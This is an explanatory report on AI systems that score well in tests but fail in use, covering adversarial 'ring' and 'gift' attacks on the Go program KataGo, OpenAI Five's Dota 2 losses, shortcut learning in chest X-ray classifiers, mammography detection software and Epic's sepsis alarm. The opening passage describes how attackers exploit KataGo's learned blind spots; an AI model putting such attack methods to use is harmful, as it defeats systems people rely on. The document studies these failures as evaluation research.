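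Wu agrees that the gift attack is different. He describes it as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so search fixes it more easily. The shape involved is quite common in normal games, where superko usually doesn't affect it and the gift is harmless. He found that the network's raw outputs didn't change when he switched the superko rule, even though the rule decides the game in these positions. His best guess is that the network has learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters. If so, the gift attack and the ring attack both exploit a learned habit that is right in nearly every game the network has played.

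The compute figures are more hopeful than the win rates. Defending against a known attack took little compute, and in the repeated rounds the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. Finding attacks was the bottleneck. Tseng and colleagues suggest that if developers could find them much faster, they might be able to train on enough variants to cover the whole family. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it. None of these approaches has yet produced a Go program that withstands a new attacker.

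### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has kept improving. Its training site announced two strong new networks in March and April 2026, both from outside contributors working with the company ZhiziGo. In about August 2026, the analysis service AI Sensei reported that KataGo had released transformer-based networks that made fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of a new adversary trained against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. These networks have higher ratings than the ones that lost, but the earlier networks' ratings did not reveal their weakness.

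Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved because some unusual combination will still defeat it. The improvement is probably real. But Wu has been adding the known positions to the training set, so success on them can't show how KataGo would do against an attacker looking for others. More than three years after the first repair, no repair has been verified.

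### Forty-two losses in Dota 2

In 2019 OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a program that controlled all five heroes on one side in the video game Dota 2. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. One team beat it ten times, accounting for almost a quarter of its losses.

If losses were spread randomly across thousands of games, no team should have come close to ten wins unless it had played an enormous number of games. This team was either exceptionally good or had found something it could repeat. The totals aren't enough to tell which, and it would be wrong to call this an exploit like the ring without a record of how the team won and how many attempts it needed. If it was a trick, it didn't spread far during the matches, since all the other teams together won only 32 games.

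## Why did medical image classifiers do well in tests and badly on some patients?

The inputs on which medical image classifiers fail come from ordinary patients, and rarely from an opponent like the ones that beat KataGo. Between 2018 and 2021, several research teams re-examined chest X-ray classifiers that had scored very well in tests. Some had learned to spot signs of treatment or to recognise the hospital that took the image, and some missed disease more often in certain groups of patients. Nearly all were research models with no record of use in diagnosis, so they have no deployment date or discovery time. They show how a test can miss a serious flaw, which also matters for products in clinical use, such as mammography software.

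### How developers tested the classifiers

A medical image classifier takes an image and outputs a score for each condition it was trained to detect, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Developers usually start with a neural network that can already sort everyday photographs and train it further on labelled X-rays from a large public collection. One of the best known, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software labelled these images by searching radiologists' written reports for mentions of 14 conditions.

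Developers hold back some patients' images for testing, so a network can't score well just by memorising the training images. But those patients went to the same hospital as the training patients, were scanned on the same machines, and had their images labelled by the same software, so the test images can contain the same shortcuts and labelling errors.

### The drain that treats the disease

In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has escaped into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore show a drain, which is much easier to see than the collapse. A classifier can score well by detecting drains, but it will then tend to miss untreated patients.

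*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in a research model, a public reproduction of Stanford's CheXNet classifier. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then sorted all the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

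| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain (80%) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 60% |

If all three AUCs used the same comparison images, the overall figure would be about 0.91, the weighted average of the other two, but the images probably differed somewhat. The gap between the subgroups is still large, and the classifier did worse on the more dangerous cases, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually harmless. The subgroups' weights would also be different in an emergency department, where most patients arrive before treatment. Patients without a drain made up a fifth of the collapsed lung cases in the test, but they would make up nearly all of them there.

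*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar drop in performance in both the NIH collection and Stanford's CheXpert collection after removing the images with drains.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of case that look different and carry different risks. Because the images aren't labeled by kind, the test gives one score for all of them. They described three ways to measure the problem and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

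The most systematic way to find these failures is schema completion, in which an expert decides in advance which subgroups matter and labels the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a research model that detected hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but its sensitivity was 91.1% for fractures in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% for subtle fractures. It missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general, though the test set had only 38 subtle fractures. Schema completion takes a lot of expert time and finds only failures in subgroups the expert thought of.

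In error auditing, a person looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains. This requires much less labelling and can reveal problems nobody expected. However, the auditor has to notice the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to show one. The remaining method, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to do the first search by grouping similar images.

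Some gaps in performance do not matter to patients. A model that distinguished abnormal from normal bone and joint X-rays had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images with metal hardware such as screws, and 0.76 on images of worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered the low score on worn joints clinically unimportant, because worn joints are rarely an urgent or surprising finding. Only 60% of the worn joints were labeled abnormal in the original data, so label errors may explain some of the low score.

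### Recognising the hospital

A year earlier, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had tested how well pneumonia classifiers work at a new hospital. They trained research models on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on held-back patients from both places and on X-rays from an Indiana hospital network that was not used in training. The model trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their held-back patients and 0.815 in Indiana.

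The combined AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two training hospitals. The same model had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients when each group was tested alone. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. About 90% of the images with a pneumonia label came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Ranking the images solely by hospital, with Mount Sinai above the NIH, gives an AUC of 0.861.

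To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two training hospitals. Obvious clues included the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

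Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily stop it from relying on where an image was taken. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images from portable machines came from the wards or the emergency department. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of patients against 32.8%), so recognizing the department could help a model guess whether a patient had pneumonia. The researchers noticed the reversed images only when they went through the images by hand.

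None of this proves that the pneumonia models used the shortcut, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment. They built five groups of 20,000 patients. In every group, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
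|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on internal tests and the worse it tended to do on patients in Indiana. The model with the best internal score had the worst external score, so a developer who chose among these five models by internal score would have picked the least useful one for a new hospital.

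The main external results are less certain than this experiment suggests. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 result is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. External performance was significantly lower in three of five comparisons, and models trained on one hospital alone did not do significantly worse in Indiana. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which explains part of its high rate.

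Still, the practical difference was large. With the cut-off set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model trained on both hospitals wrongly flagged 29% of images without pneumonia at those hospitals and 77% in Indiana. Only 1.3% of the patients it flagged in Indiana had pneumonia, barely above the 1.0% rate among all patients there.

Zech and colleagues also warned that testing at another hospital would miss some shortcuts. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a classifier that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung might do well at every hospital and still fail on untreated patients. Testing elsewhere helps find shortcuts that are local to one site, but finding those that come from standard medical practice requires sorting the cases by subgroup.

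### COVID-19 classifiers

A more extreme case arose early in the pandemic, when researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Many took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a model could get every answer right just by recognising the collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained several networks on data assembled the way published papers had done it. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked, the models did very well on held-back images from the same data, but their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals.

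The researchers then mapped which parts of each image had influenced the result. The models often relied on text markers, image corners and the patient's position, sometimes alongside the lungs and sometimes instead of them. The researchers expected a second dataset, with images from a single region, to contain fewer misleading differences, but training on it did not help much, and performance still dropped on outside images.

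These were research models too. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The flaw therefore probably did little direct harm.

Developers can look for such shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one irrelevant feature, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can tell the COVID-19 images from the others, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, and neither in three collections that medical professionals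 had curated. The check covers only the features for which someone has built a detector.

Public datasets still have these problems. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists text markers and left-right labels among the features that models exploit in two of the most widely used datasets. One of them, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, also contains far more critically ill patients than a typical hospital treats.

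### Missed disease by patient group

A patient's age or sex, unlike a drain or a metal token, is often already in the records, so an evaluator can check these subgroups directly. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, checked them in research models trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three combined (707,626 images). The models' average AUCs were between 0.81 and 0.86, at or near the best published at the time.

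The study measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The dataset had race and insurance information only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care, so those comparisons leave out about 100,000 images.

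The NIH data were an exception to the general pattern, with higher underdiagnosis among men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the test set had only 37 images of patients over 80 labelled "no finding", and because the NIH Clinical Center admits only people whose illness it is studying.

The patient groups whose disease was missed more often generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models selectively label these patients as healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates.

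Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, replied that such a study can't separate a biased model from biased data. One of their objections was that disease rates differ between groups. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of white patients and 9% of Asian and Black patients had a "no finding" label. Among women under 40, the label applied to 15% of white, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black patients. The models applied one cut-off to everyone. If a network can tell from an image that a patient is young, and has learned that young patients are more often healthy, it will give every young patient a slightly lower disease score, including those who are ill, and more of them will fall below the cut-off. This would produce more missed disease and fewer false alarms among young patients, which is the combination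 that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found.

Their other main objection is that the labels may be wrong. Suppose doctors tend to overlook disease in one group and write "no finding" in the reports. The test will then show no bias in a model that copies the doctors' mistakes, and will count it as an error when a model correctly spots the disease they missed. Software extracted the labels from the written reports, which could also introduce errors. Its "no finding" labels scored only 0.76 out of 1 against radiologists' annotations, on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

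The objections are strong against any claim about what caused the gaps, but they don't show that the gaps are harmless. If a triage program sends a sick patient to the back of the queue, the patient is worse off whatever the cause. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged both the differences in disease rates and the possibility of biased labels, and argued that equal underdiagnosis rates were still desirable. The cause matters mainly for deciding how to fix the gaps. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, developers can correct for different disease rates by rebalancing the training data or adjusting the cut-offs. If the labels are biased, experts have to label the images again.

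Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that using a separate cut-off for each group requires knowing which group each patient belongs to, that small groups provide too little data to set the cut-offs accurately, and that equalising missed disease can create large differences in false alarms between groups.

### What newer models show

Some newer models learn without disease labels, by matching X-rays to the text of radiologists' reports. They can then answer questions about conditions that nobody labelled for them, and they might pick up fewer labelling biases. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, mainly on a research model called CheXzero, using five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

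On 666 CheXpert images, the model matched or beat three radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But its rates of missed disease differed significantly more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did on all three. On MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. Among women, the rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

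This study answers part of the earlier objection. Radiologists, not software reading reports, labelled the CheXpert test images, and the human readers saw the same images as the model, with the same disease rates. The readers' smaller gaps suggest that large gaps are avoidable on those images. The study doesn't settle the question of the cut-off, because the model again used one cut-off for all groups. Some of the subgroups were also small. In the Spanish collection, the model's rate of missing a breathing tube in the neck differed by 100 percentage points between young and very old patients, but only 163 images showed such a tube.

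Yang and colleagues could also predict a patient's sex, age group and race from the model's internal representation, with AUCs of 0.92 for women, 0.94 for ages 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists could judge sex fairly well but did only slightly better than chance on race. The model could be using this demographic information to adjust its disease scores by group, as in the example of the young patients, but these results don't prove that it does.

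### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

Checking by age, sex and race would not have revealed the chest drain problem, so researchers have tried to find subgroups on which a classifier does badly without knowing in advance what they are. The usual method uses the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image just before its final answer. Images that the network treats as similar have similar lists, so a clustering program can group them. The researchers then rank the clusters by error rate, and an expert examines the worst ones and tries to name what their images have in common.

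Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple form of clustering to divide the X-rays of collapsed lungs into two to five groups. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% in one with few, a difference an expert would probably have noticed. The same method failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where worn joints made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error one.

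Such failures may occur because training teaches a network to ignore details that don't seem to matter for its task. If the network has discarded the feature that causes its errors, clustering its internal representation won't reveal it. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) make this argument in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* and cluster the images themselves instead. The three work at AZmed, a Paris company that develops software for reading X-rays, but they trained research models for this study.

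The method breaks each image down into patterns ranging from coarse to fine and measures the strength of each. The resulting curve depends on things like sharpness, noise and the type of machine, and the method groups images with similarly shaped curves. The models were trained on Stanford images and applied to images from other hospitals. On the NIH images, their AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.835 overall and between 0.824 and 0.863 for every subgroup by age, sex and direction of view, but it was 0.645 for the worst group the method found.

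That group is hard to interpret. Its AUC is the same as that of the study's "outliers", which pool all the clusters with fewer than ten images. The group therefore seems to be a collection of unusual images rather than one kind that an expert could name. Halimi and colleagues looked at examples and at patient characteristics, but neither readily explained the difference. The models don't always do worse on unusual images. For two of the three conditions in the Spanish collection, they did better on the outliers than on average, and on new Stanford images the outliers made little difference. The method may be more useful for flagging images to which the headline metric doesn't apply than for explaining what is wrong.

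*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAPRA, which compares a classifier's error rates across groups defined in advance by attributes such as patient age or image quality. Hospitals often lack records of these attributes, so CAPRA estimates them from the image itself and corrects the estimates using a small set of images with complete records. The largest gap was 18.2 percentage points between age groups in photographs of the retina, and 50.3 points between parts of the body in photographs of skin lesions.

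Li and colleagues also used the estimated groups to improve training. They combined CAPRA with five existing training methods on three datasets, and accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was on chest X-rays, where one method did better without CAPRA than any method did with it. Adding CAPRA lowered that method's accuracy in the worst group from 77.7% to 74.5%, and its balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, from 89.5% to 81.0%.

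CAPRA's groups are easier for a doctor to understand than a cluster of unusual images, but CAPRA can only check the attributes on its list. For chest X-rays, the list covered age, sex and how the image was taken. It would not have separated patients with a chest drain from those without one unless someone already suspected that drains mattered.

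## How did clinical systems go into wide use before their weaknesses were shown?

Most of the chest X-ray classifiers in the studies above never reached patients, but software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms did. Within ten years of its approval, American radiologists were using it on most screening mammograms. Large studies in ordinary clinics then found no benefit. A sepsis alarm that reads patient records, installed in hundreds of American hospitals, has a similar history. Both products had good test results, but the tests had not measured what doctors most needed to know.

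### The approval of mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans a mammogram and marks possible signs of cancer. The radiologist then decides whether the patient needs more tests. In June 1998 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, approved the ImageChecker, a CAD system made by R2 Technology. Radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram in the usual way first, then switch on the marks and look again at the marked areas.

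The approval rested on the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. Radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers without the software and almost 88 with it. The FDA explained that about half of the cancers radiologists miss have visible signs that they overlook, while the other half look benign. It was therefore reasonable to expect that pointing out suspicious areas would help with the first half. An advisory panel endorsed the product unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. An FDA medical officer had told the panel that the software could mark 31 to 44% more mammograms for further review, so the regulator knew that false alarms might be a problem.

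Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015 Medicare was paying clinics about $7 per examination and many private insurers were paying more than $20, whether or not the software found any more cancers. These payments came to over $400 million a year.

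### Results in ordinary clinics

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study that an accompanying editorial called the most comprehensive so far, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. The researchers used cancer registries to find out which women received a diagnosis within a year. Seven clinics started using the ImageChecker during the study, so the researchers could compare those clinics' results before and after.

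At those seven clinics, specificity fell by three percentage points, so three more healthy women in every 100 had a false alarm. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%. The study was therefore good evidence that CAD led to more false alarms and biopsies, but it could not rule out a benefit. Fenton's team estimated that a reliable answer on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. No radiologist could have learned the answer from personal experience, because someone who reads 1,500 mammograms a year sees only seven or eight cancers.

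In Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*, Fenton called it "unfortunate that the use of the software has proliferated so widely" before anyone was certain of its benefits. A larger study in 2011 covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at the centres that adopted CAD, and that sensitivity did not change. The larger study thus found much less harm than the first, but still no benefit.

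Supporters of CAD reasonably pointed out that these studies mainly covered film mammograms, which clinics were replacing with digital ones, and that many of the radiologists were still learning to use the software. To address both points, Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 clinics between 2003 and 2009.

| | Fenton's study, before CAD | Fenton's study, after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
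|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of the differences in the last two columns is statistically significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience does not explain it. The researchers also found no benefit in any subgroup by age, breast density or time since the last mammogram. Unlike the chest-drain failure, the weakness of CAD was not confined to a hidden subgroup, so sorting the cases more finely would not have exposed it.

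One comparison suggested that CAD could do harm. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from only part of their data. CAD use was also not randomized, so radiologists may have used it more often on difficult mammograms.

Earlier studies had given contradictory results, so 2007 is a fair date for the first sound public evidence. The discovery time was therefore about nine years. For digital mammography, the strongest evidence came 17 years after the original approval.

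### Why marking cancers may not help

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 50 have cancer. A radiologist working alone finds 40 of the cancers, a sensitivity of 80%. A program marks 42, a sensitivity of 84%. But the radiologist would have found 36 of those 42 without the program, so it marks only six of the ten cancers that the radiologist would have missed.

Write M for the number of cancers the radiologist misses alone, s for the share of these that the software marks, and a for the share of those marks that the radiologist acts on. Write D for the cancers that the radiologist would have caught alone but dismisses because the software left them unmarked. The net gain is

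M × s × a − D

In the example, M is 10 and s is 0.6. If the radiologist acts on a third of the useful marks, the software helps find two more cancers. If the radiologist also dismisses two of the four visible cancers that have no mark, the net gain is zero. The formula does not include the program's overall sensitivity, so high overall sensitivity does not guarantee a gain.

There are good reasons to expect a to be low. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic claim about CAD, that it finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women. CAD would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks among those women, so a radiologist would have to dismiss two to four false marks per woman and still recognise the one mark that showed the extra cancer. Some evidence also suggests that D is above zero. Lehman and colleagues cite a study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain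 visible lesions abnormal if CAD had not marked them.

Test sets make the trade-off between finding more cancers and raising more false alarms look much better than it is, because they contain so many cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer had appeared after an apparently normal mammogram. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 cases, up from 32.2%, while false alarms rose from 16.9% to 23.9% of the other readings, or about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Among ordinary screened women, of whom about five in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes would produce around 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. This calculation is rough, but Fenton's team estimated a similar figure from clinical data, with 157 women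 called back for each additional cancer found.

Test sets continued to give encouraging results. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, a 2014 study, used 100 sets of images, 30 of which showed cancer. CAD raised specialists' sensitivity from 81.1% to 84.3% and trainees' from 75.4% to 78.0%.

Lehman and colleagues found that clinics using CAD detected more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.9 without it), but no more invasive cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, often accompanied by specks of calcium that CAD is good at spotting. It tends to progress slowly, if at all, so finding more of it may save few lives.

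The FDA now requires makers of this kind of software to show that it improves readers' performance and to test it on enough cases from important subgroups, according to the copy of its rules in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. This is a better standard than counting the cancers a program marks. However, a maker can meet it with a reader study, and CAD had improved readers' sensitivity in such studies.

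### The MASAI trial

A year after Fenton's study, *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) argued that CAD would still become more important if its designers dealt with some neglected problems. Newer programs based on deep learning have partly confirmed this prediction. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public screening programme that randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI.

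Besides marking suspicious areas, the AI determined how many radiologists read each examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how the program, Transpara 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also consult the program's findings while they read.

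*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a July 2026 position paper, gives the later results. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, a rise of 29%, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

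Finding more cancers does not establish a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. This result came last because interval cancers take time to appear. The AI group had 12% fewer of them. The trial was designed to test only whether AI-supported reading was no worse than the standard method, so this is good evidence that AI-supported reading did not miss more cancers but weaker evidence that it missed fewer. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

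The MASAI trial avoided the main weakness of the early CAD studies by measuring what radiologists and software achieved together, among women with the usual low rate of cancer. The software also saved radiologists' time, so it would have been useful even if it had found no extra cancers.

The result may not apply to other products or other countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review, puts the average AUC of such programs working alone at about 0.89, but estimates that the figure in a new setting could range from 0.73 to 0.96. It notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one system, has shown a rise in cancer detection. No trial has yet reported the effect on deaths.

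An update to Transpara improved its performance on cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not on those they had missed. *Performance across different versions* compared version 1.7 of the software with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

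### A sepsis alarm in the patient record

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient record software to many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from the patient's record and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

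That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent evaluation. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552 of them. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

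Many of the model's correct alerts did not help, because doctors had already begun treatment. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. It issued alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

The two AUCs differ largely because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores recorded after the clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's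 definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

A second Michigan study, in 2024, measured how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the model was right 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes accuracy at that early stage as no better than a coin toss. Orders for tests and drugs predict sepsis well, but only once a doctor already suspects it. The model seems to have used them as a shortcut, much as the X-ray classifier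 used chest drains.

In response to the 2021 study, Epic said the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It added that their threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see its full formula and accuracy figures. The point about tuning is fair, but changing the threshold would not change the AUC, and raising it would have pushed the share of missed cases above 67%. A hospital that can read the formula still has to compare the scores with its own patients' outcomes to learn how well the model works.

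The model was released in 2018, and its weaknesses became known about three years later, in June 2021. The Michigan data that revealed them ended in October 2019, so more than half of that time passed after the data were collected.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local adjustment on 31,951 visits to three Boston-area hospitals.

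| Evaluation | Version | What the AUC counts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | Epic's definition of sepsis | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | Each hospital stay | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | Each visit | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Each visit | 0.82–0.92 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Each score, for the next 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Each visit | 0.86 |
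| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Scores through the stay, for the next 8 hours | 0.62 |

The new version did better than the old one in all four health systems, and the outside results were close to Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. It also kept most of its advantage when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Still, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share varied from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a setting that works at one hospital could work poorly at another. The model also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the evaluation.

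Tuttle and colleagues calculated both AUCs from the same patients. The higher one uses a single score per visit. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, so any earlier false alerts didn't count. Patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, which left little time for a false alert. The lower one uses scores checked repeatedly during the stay, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Counted that way, there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

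Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. The smaller drop in the study by Wong and colleagues suggests that local adjustment improves these results.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the repaired second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

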